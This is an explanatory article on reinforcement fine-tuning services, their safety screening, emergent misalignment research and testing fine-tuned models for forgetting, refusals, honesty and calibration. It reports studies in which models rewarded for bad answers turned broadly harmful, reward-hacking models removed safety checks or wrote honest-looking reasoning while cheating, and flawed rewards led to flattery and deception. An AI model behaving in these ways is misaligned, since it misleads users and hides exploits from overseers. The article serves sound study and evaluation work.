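A screening program can look for harmful answers in a supervised fine-tuning file, but in reinforcement fine-tuning the model hasn't written its answers yet. A file of ordinary health questions looks the same whether the grader rewards good advice or bad. OpenAI and Microsoft don't mention any review of the grader's purpose in their guides to the method.

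Harmful answers can also look harmless. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of models that score answers, includes a question from the parent of a two-year-old who has just had a first seizure with a fever. The sound answer is to see a doctor that day, but the harmful one calmly says that an emergency visit is usually unnecessary. It contains no hate, sex, violence or encouragement of self-harm, so a filter for those would pass it.

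None of the 13 categories is about flattery, deception or sales pressure. The "advice" category might cover some of the harm, but OpenAI defines it only as advice that violates its policies. The travel assistant with the false deadline could probably pass every test.

*Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, summarizes an Anthropic study in which safety training with chat-style prompts made a model behave well in chat-style tests, but the model still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. A provider that tests only written answers could therefore miss a model that answers politely and then misuses a customer's tools.

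### Microsoft, Amazon and open-weight services

According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company also screens the data before training and tests the finished model in simulated conversations, but only for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Customers don't pay for training if the data or the model fails these checks. The document names GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so customers training o4-mini or GPT-5 would need to confirm that the same rules apply.

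Customers can't change Microsoft's thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters. In an older forum thread, *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*, a developer called the flagging of fine-tuning data "absurd" and had heard that companies with managed Microsoft accounts could have content moderation turned off. Such an exemption may not help with fine-tuning, which has separate checks.

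Microsoft also filters its models while people are using them. Its *Default safety policies* cover the four kinds of harm, protected material, and prompts designed to hijack a model. These filters could stop some harmful answers that the earlier tests missed, but the policies don't list flattery or deception either.

Amazon doesn't seem to publish a comparable list of categories or thresholds for reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock. Its general acceptable use policy bans illegal and fraudulent uses, but a clinic or moderation company should ask AWS which checks apply to its data and finished model.

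Thinking Machines could screen the answers that customers send to Tinker for training, but it doesn't see the grader that scored them. Once a customer downloads a trained open-weight model, the provider can no longer filter its answers or shut it down. The remaining limits on its use are the law, the model's license and the customer's own judgment.

| Service | Check on training data | Check on finished model | Where the grader runs |
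|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated screening | 13 categories | OpenAI, or customer's server in the Agent RFT beta |
| Microsoft Foundry | Four kinds of harm | Same four | Microsoft, or customer's server in preview |
| Amazon Bedrock | Ask AWS | Ask AWS | AWS |
| Tinker, Together | Check the contract | Up to the customer after download | Customer's computer |

### Training o3-mini to give wrong answers

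OpenAI has tested what happens when a grader explicitly rewards bad answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained o3-mini using an internal version of the company's reinforcement fine-tuning service. They used 6,000 synthetic prompts and covered health, law, car maintenance and programming. They instructed another model, o1, to grade the answers and give high scores to inaccurate advice or insecure code. For comparison, they trained other copies of o3-mini with a grader that rewarded accurate advice or secure code.

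They then asked the trained models 44 questions unrelated to the training, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The original o3-mini and the models trained to be right never gave such an answer. Many of the models trained to be wrong did, generally more often as training went on.

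Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general bad behavior "emergent misalignment". OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from supervised fine-tuning, in which GPT-4o learned to give wrong car maintenance advice. When a user then asked it for quick ways to make money, its first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

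The o3-mini results varied between training runs. The health run collapsed, so that model never earned a high reward or showed any misalignment. In other runs, later checkpoints gave more incoherent answers, and Wang and colleagues reported results from the last checkpoint that stayed below their incoherence limit. Misalignment was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, which suggests that safety training gave some protection.

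Earlier experiments had shown the effect only when models copied bad answers written by another model, and those answers might have carried hints of a bad character. Here the model received only a score, but its behavior still changed on unrelated subjects. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many personas from their original training text. A reckless persona is good at giving bad car advice, so rewarding that advice makes the persona more active everywhere.

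In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo et al. (2026) support part of this explanation. They found that general misalignment fits the bad training data better than misbehavior limited to one subject, and is more stable. A model could learn the narrow version only when they added a penalty, like the one in GRPO, for moving away from the original model.

### Detecting and reversing the change

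In their reasoning, o3-mini models trained to give wrong answers sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy persona" or used names such as AntiGPT, while the original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT. OpenAI could look for these warning signs during a customer's job, but the customer can't see the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test on versions of GPT-4o trained with supervised fine-tuning. They compared the model's internal activity before and after training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into separate patterns. One pattern, which they call the "toxic persona", was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

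This pattern gave an early warning by becoming more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the 44 questions showed any misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health examples were bad, or 75% of the programming examples. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual patterns made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. A provider might therefore be able to run this kind of test on the open-weight models it trains for customers.

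The change was easy to reverse in GPT-4o. After the model had learned to write insecure code, 30 more training steps on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score on the 44 questions to almost zero. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues did not report repairing o3-mini this way.

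A good score on alignment tests may also be misleading. Qureshi summarizes an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, who tried to fix it with good data, corrective training and prompts that gave the bad behavior an innocent explanation. The models then looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but certain kinds of prompts often brought the misalignment back. A customer who learns that a grader rewarded the wrong thing is safer restarting from the base model than repairing the trained one.

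### Later experiments with reinforcement learning

Later research suggests that the spread from grader exploitation to broader misalignment depends heavily on the model, the task and the tests. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open-weight models that consistently learned to exploit their graders but showed serious misalignment only in some tests (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports frequent exploitation without broad misalignment.

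These two studies concern unintended exploits, while OpenAI's o3-mini grader was designed to reward bad answers. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference in their own work. A model in the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on programming tests about 80% of the time gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. But it was more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools a question required, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal. A provider that tested only for openly malicious answers would have missed both changes.

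Golechha and colleagues also tried a penalty for moving away from the original model. They saw more misalignment without it, which fits Soligo's result. But with the penalty, the models wrote reasoning about solving the problem properly while cheating. A customer might therefore get a better-behaved model whose reasoning is less useful for finding exploits.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* addresses careless rewards more directly. It covers 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, trained in three environments where flawed rewards could encourage flattery, manipulation or deception. Larger models were safer in some environments and more harmful in others, and earlier safety training also reduced harm in some cases and increased it in others. A customer therefore can't assume that a larger base model, or one with more safety training, will make up for a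 bad reward.

### Who should set the limits

One position is that the developer should have some rules that no customer's reward can override. The people harmed by a fraudulent message or a false sales deadline never agreed to the customer's terms, so the customer's consent isn't enough. Another reason, from the o3-mini experiment, is that a company that deliberately trains for one bad behavior may also get others it didn't expect. But broad rules also block legitimate work. TensorZero's ordinary newspaper samples failed OpenAI's screening, and a crisis line could have much more trouble passing.

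Another position is that customers should be free to train anything the law allows. Hospitals and security firms know their fields better than a model provider does, and regulators and professional bodies already supervise many of them. OpenAI says its policies don't replace legal requirements or professional duties. Customers of open-weight models already have much of this freedom. But the law often acts only after someone has been hurt, and it may not prohibit a flattering or overconfident assistant. This position is more convincing for a hospital with trained staff and clear duties to its patients than for an anonymous customer selling to the public.

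A provider could review graders as well as data. Anyone who read the o3-mini grader's instructions would have seen that they rewarded wrong answers, and reading one page of instructions takes less work than checking 6,000 prompts. Grader review is less effective against careless rewards, because a reward such as "1 for each sale" looks normal. Customers may also object to showing a provider the expert judgment in their graders, and the provider can't read a grader that runs on someone else's server.

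The provider could avoid some of these problems by testing the grader's scores. It could send the grader pairs of answers, one honest and one harmful, and count how often the harmful one scores higher. The travel company's grader would fail this test if it scored the false deadline above the honest offer. The provider can run this test even when it can't see the grader's code.

However, the test pairs have to be well chosen. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* trained scoring models on 1,000 pairs from medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. The models then preferred harmful answers in seven other subjects, yet their overall accuracy on a standard benchmark fell by less than 5.5 points. The study used two models from one laboratory and didn't test whether a bad scoring model produces a bad assistant, but it suggests that a good benchmark score is poor evidence that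 a grader is safe.

A provider could reasonably set a few absolute limits and allow verified customers exceptions to its other rules. According to the 2025 account, OpenAI might remove its default moderation for safety researchers who asked. A provider could do the same for the security firm after confirming that the firm's clients had agreed to the tests, and still require the trained model to refuse requests from strangers. If the firm hosts its own grader, the provider should repeat the paired-answer test during training, because the firm could change the grader after the first review.

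## Checking that other abilities and safety survive

A model that gets better at handling insurance claims may get worse at writing code, refusing dangerous requests or admitting that it doesn't know something. Researchers call this forgetting. In most experiments on harmless tasks, reinforcement fine-tuning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but careful settings can close much of the gap. There is less evidence on safety, so customers need to test it separately.

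### Why learning from its own answers may change a model less

Reinforcement fine-tuning can only reinforce answers that the model already gives some of the time, while supervised fine-tuning usually trains the model to copy answers from another source. So when a prompt has many right answers, reinforcement fine-tuning tends to reinforce ones close to what the model would have written anyway.

KL divergence measures how far a model has moved. If the base model gives answer y with probability p(y) and the fine-tuned model gives it with probability q(y), then:

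$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The result is 0 if the two models behave identically. It grows when the fine-tuned model rarely gives answers that the base model often gave.

Suppose the insurer's base model words a correct decision in one of two ways. It writes "Covered under clause 4" 90% of the time and "Clause 4 applies, so we will pay" 10% of the time. The insurer's old letters all use the second wording, and after supervised fine-tuning on them the model uses it 99% of the time:

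$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 4.05 - 0.23 = 3.82$$

In reinforcement fine-tuning, both wordings score 1, so neither has an advantage. The probabilities stay at 90% and 10%, and the divergence is 0. The two models are equally accurate, but only the one trained by the other method has changed. If one of the answers were wrong, this difference would disappear, because both methods would have to shift probability to the right one.

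Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved in *RL's Razor* that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training with pass-or-fail rewards ends at the fully correct model closest to the starting one. Real neural networks don't generally meet those assumptions, so the proof explains why training tends to stay close to the starting model but doesn't guarantee that it will.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) simulated how learning new behavior affects old behavior. When each had its own bell curve, which is probably closer to a language model, reinforcement learning left the old behavior largely intact and imitation damaged it. When a single curve had to represent both, reinforcement learning was more likely to erase the old behavior. This second result matched an older intuition that reinforcement learning would erase more because it concentrates probability on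 a few good answers.

### Evidence on forgetting

Shenfeld's team trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning with dozens of combinations of settings for each. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding. Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

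KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting fairly well, explaining 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship didn't always hold in their experiments, so a low divergence can't replace testing.

The table compares the two methods on larger models. Changes are in percentage points, and a negative loss means the other scores improved slightly.

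| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
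| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning did teach instruction following better, but at a much higher cost to Llama's other abilities.

Both teams traced the difference to where the training answers came from. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on the correct answers it had sampled itself, it forgot roughly as little as with GRPO. A method that used both good and bad answers from other models caused roughly as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Chen's team found that supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote a new set of training answers at the start of each pass.

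A customer may also train the same model on several tasks in turn. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, this way on seven sets of questions about images. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's best score by an average of 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, the original model scored 47.5%, the supervised model 30.6% and the GRPO model 48.3%.

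Those results have some exceptions. A model trained with ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro when prompted to reason, but gained 1 point when it wasn't. The model also learned one of the seven tasks, answering questions about medical images, far better from supervised fine-tuning than from GRPO (62.2% against 41.3%), so GRPO may have changed the model less on that task partly because the model learned less. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that the same base model lost 7% on a perception test after training only on reasoning rewards.

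### Learning rate, style and low-rank updates

The strongest challenge to these findings concerns the learning rate. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated the experiment behind the worst result in the table, Llama's 38.5-point loss. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain in general knowledge with essentially no loss elsewhere. In a tool-use experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, gentler settings lowered the score on the new task by about 1 point but preserved about 9 points on the old ones.

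The learning rate may also explain part of Lai's result, since the supervised runs used ten times the rate of the reinforcement runs. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Shenfeld's team tried five learning rates for each method and still found a gap. However, their lowest rate may not have been low enough.

Joshi and colleagues themselves found a case where learning from the model's own answers helped. They compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen the example answer guides the model's own attempts. On bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning 7.3, with the average loss elsewhere limited to 3 points. Most of their experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, so the results don't establish that supervised fine-tuning generally matches it.

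Another possible cause is style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to show that training on correct answers can damage earlier knowledge if it also teaches a particular way of writing them. Training on the insurer's old letters could have this effect. This explanation is compatible with the one based on the model's own answers, because those are already in the model's style.

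Hosted services often train a small add-on instead of all the weights, as OpenAI did. Lai's team trained all the weights, so the gap between the methods might be smaller on a hosted service. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that low-rank updates or a moderate learning rate kept supervised fine-tuning close to the original model. But *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that training all the weights could cause just as little forgetting at a lower learning rate. So a customer can't assume that a low-rank service protects old abilities at every setting.

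### New versions of the same task

Keeping old abilities is different from applying a new one when the rules change. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested the latter with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right".

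| Task with the new rule | Starting score | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The reinforcement runs followed a first round of supervised fine-tuning, which the model needed to produce answers in a stable format, so the result doesn't support skipping supervised fine-tuning altogether.

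The training examples may have been too uniform. When Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) varied the instructions and included chains of thought in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also found that the result depends on the source and amount of supervised data. An insurer that expects its policy wording to change could train on several versions and keep another for testing, whichever method it uses.

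### Refusals, honesty and confidence

Good scores on old benchmarks don't show that a model still refuses harmful requests. Chen's team included two safety tests in their measure of forgetting, but averaged those scores with the others, so a gain in mathematics could hide a loss of safety.

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight Qwen models five sets of harmful prompts before and after training on mathematics or code. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by about 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by about 25 after supervised fine-tuning.

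The two supervised models came from other teams and had learned from different data, so the data may account for some of the difference in results. Two of the six reinforcement comparisons also began with a mathematics model that gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts in the largest set. Its large improvements pulled down the average.

Most customers start from a safer model, so the result for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is more relevant to them. On the largest set, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised its share of harmful answers from 9.9% to 15.7%. This was a much smaller increase than in the two supervised models built on it, which reached 27.5% and 50.3%. Most of the team worked at AWS, which sells reinforcement fine-tuning.

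Cho and colleagues also proved that safety stays the same if an answer's chance of earning the reward is unrelated to its safety. That condition is plausible for school mathematics but less so for a sales assistant, because a misleading answer may sell more. It doesn't hold for graders that reward harmful errors, like the one OpenAI used to train o3-mini to give wrong advice.

Training can make a model less honest even when the grader rewards only correct answers. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open-weight models on mathematics and then gave them problems with missing or contradictory information. They instructed the models to answer "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 30% of one set before training and 8% afterward. The training problems all had answers, so answering "I don't know" had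 never earned a reward.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, raised the figure to 85%. But it also lowered the score on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, to 85%, from 90% with ordinary reinforcement training. Song and colleagues didn't test supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show which method harms honesty more.

A model may also become too confident. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that GRPO training on mathematics raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on wrong answers. Accuracy improved, but confidence became a worse guide to it. If the insurer sends only low-confidence claims to an adjuster, it might send almost none after training.

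All these comparisons used open-weight models, so they don't show how harmless reinforcement fine-tuning affects refusals, honesty or calibration in closed models such as o4-mini and GPT-5. A model could also pass OpenAI's safety tests and still invent facts or refuse reasonable requests.

### The before-and-after test

The customer should choose the tests and the largest acceptable drop on each before seeing the fine-tuned model's results. Otherwise, a large gain on the main task makes it tempting to excuse a drop elsewhere. The limits below are examples.

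| What to test | Example for the insurer | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Written answers in mathematics, coding and general knowledge | 3 points |
| Refusing harmful requests | Requests for help with faking an injury or setting an undetectable fire | 1 point |
| Answering harmless requests | Questions from a fraud investigator about how people stage accidents | 2 points |
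| Honesty | Claims with the deciding document removed, where the right answer is "I can't tell" | 2 points |
| Calibration | Stated confidence compared with adjusters' decisions | 5-point increase in the gap |
| Instruction following | A required format, length or language that code can check | 3 points |
| Other company tasks | Customer emails and summaries of medical reports | 2 points on each |

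The refusal tests need both harmful and harmless requests, because a model could get full marks on the harmful ones by refusing everything and on the harmless ones by refusing nothing.

Each limit should apply to the score in a single area, not to the average across areas. If one of nine scores falls by 18 points and the other eight don't change, the average falls by only 2 points.

The general tests should include questions that need written answers as well as multiple-choice ones. In Joshi's experiments, most of the damage was in coding, mathematics, instruction following and safety, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. The test prompt should also match the one the company will use, since the ReMax model's MMLU-Pro score fell only when the model was prompted to reason.

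Both models should get the same cases, system prompt, tools and settings. The insurer should save the base model's answers in case the provider retires it. Running the base model twice shows how much scores vary without training. The insurer should choose a checkpoint that has passed the checks for reward hacking, because a learned exploit may affect behavior on other tasks.

Since both models answer the same questions, the insurer can count the answers that changed. If b answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right out of n, the loss and its standard error are:

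$$\text{loss} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

Suppose 21 of 300 answers became wrong and 9 became right. The loss is 4 points, with a 95% range of about 0.5 to 7.5. That exceeds a 3-point limit, although the true loss could be below it. Small tests can also miss real losses. If 10% of answers change but the score stays level, the insurer needs about 430 questions to rule out a 3-point loss. Even a perfect result can't rule out rare failures, since a model that gives no harmful answers to 300 requests could still have a true failure rate of about 1%.

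A small set of tests may be enough for choosing among checkpoints. Joshi's team found that tests of general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts led to the same choices as their full set of nine. The insurer could run three such tests on every checkpoint and the full set on the one it plans to use. Training statistics are a poor substitute, because neither the size of the weight changes nor the training loss distinguished the team's damaging runs from its safe ones.

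### What to do if a loss is too large

The insurer can choose the checkpoint with the best claims score among those that pass every limit. If none passes, it can train again with a lower learning rate. In Joshi's chemistry experiment, choosing settings only for the new task raised the score on that task by another 2.2 points but lowered performance elsewhere by 7.1 more points.

If an ability declined, the insurer can mix other tasks into the training. If honesty fell, it can add claims with missing documents and have the grader reward "I can't tell" on those claims only. If the model forgot an earlier task, the insurer can bring back some of that task's prompts. In *Beyond Forgetting* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models that wrote new answers to old prompts while learning new tasks did about as well on average as models trained on all the tasks together. The added cases must be different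 from the acceptance tests.

The insurer should add GRPO's penalty for drift if the service allows it, as Tinker does. The penalty may not help much with forgetting, since Chen's team got similar results with and without it in most experiments. In Lai's experiment, removing it made training unstable and lowered one score from 88.5% to 74.2% on a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't in a picture. A strong penalty can also stop the model from learning the new task, so the insurer should rerun the claims test too.

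**The insurer can send only claims to the fine-tuned model** and use the base model, or a newer one, for everything else. This is often the cheapest solution when fine-tuning has made the model worse only at other work. Thomson Reuters, whose early fine-tuned models got worse at other tasks, now uses its own model alongside several others. But this doesn't fix problems with the claims themselves. If the model invents a decision when the plumber's report is missing, the insurer has to retrain it or have code check for the report before the model sees the claim.

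After any retraining, the insurer should run all the tests again, because a change that restores one ability may damage another. For example, adding unanswerable claims to the training data could make the model output "I can't tell" even when the file contains all the necessary information.
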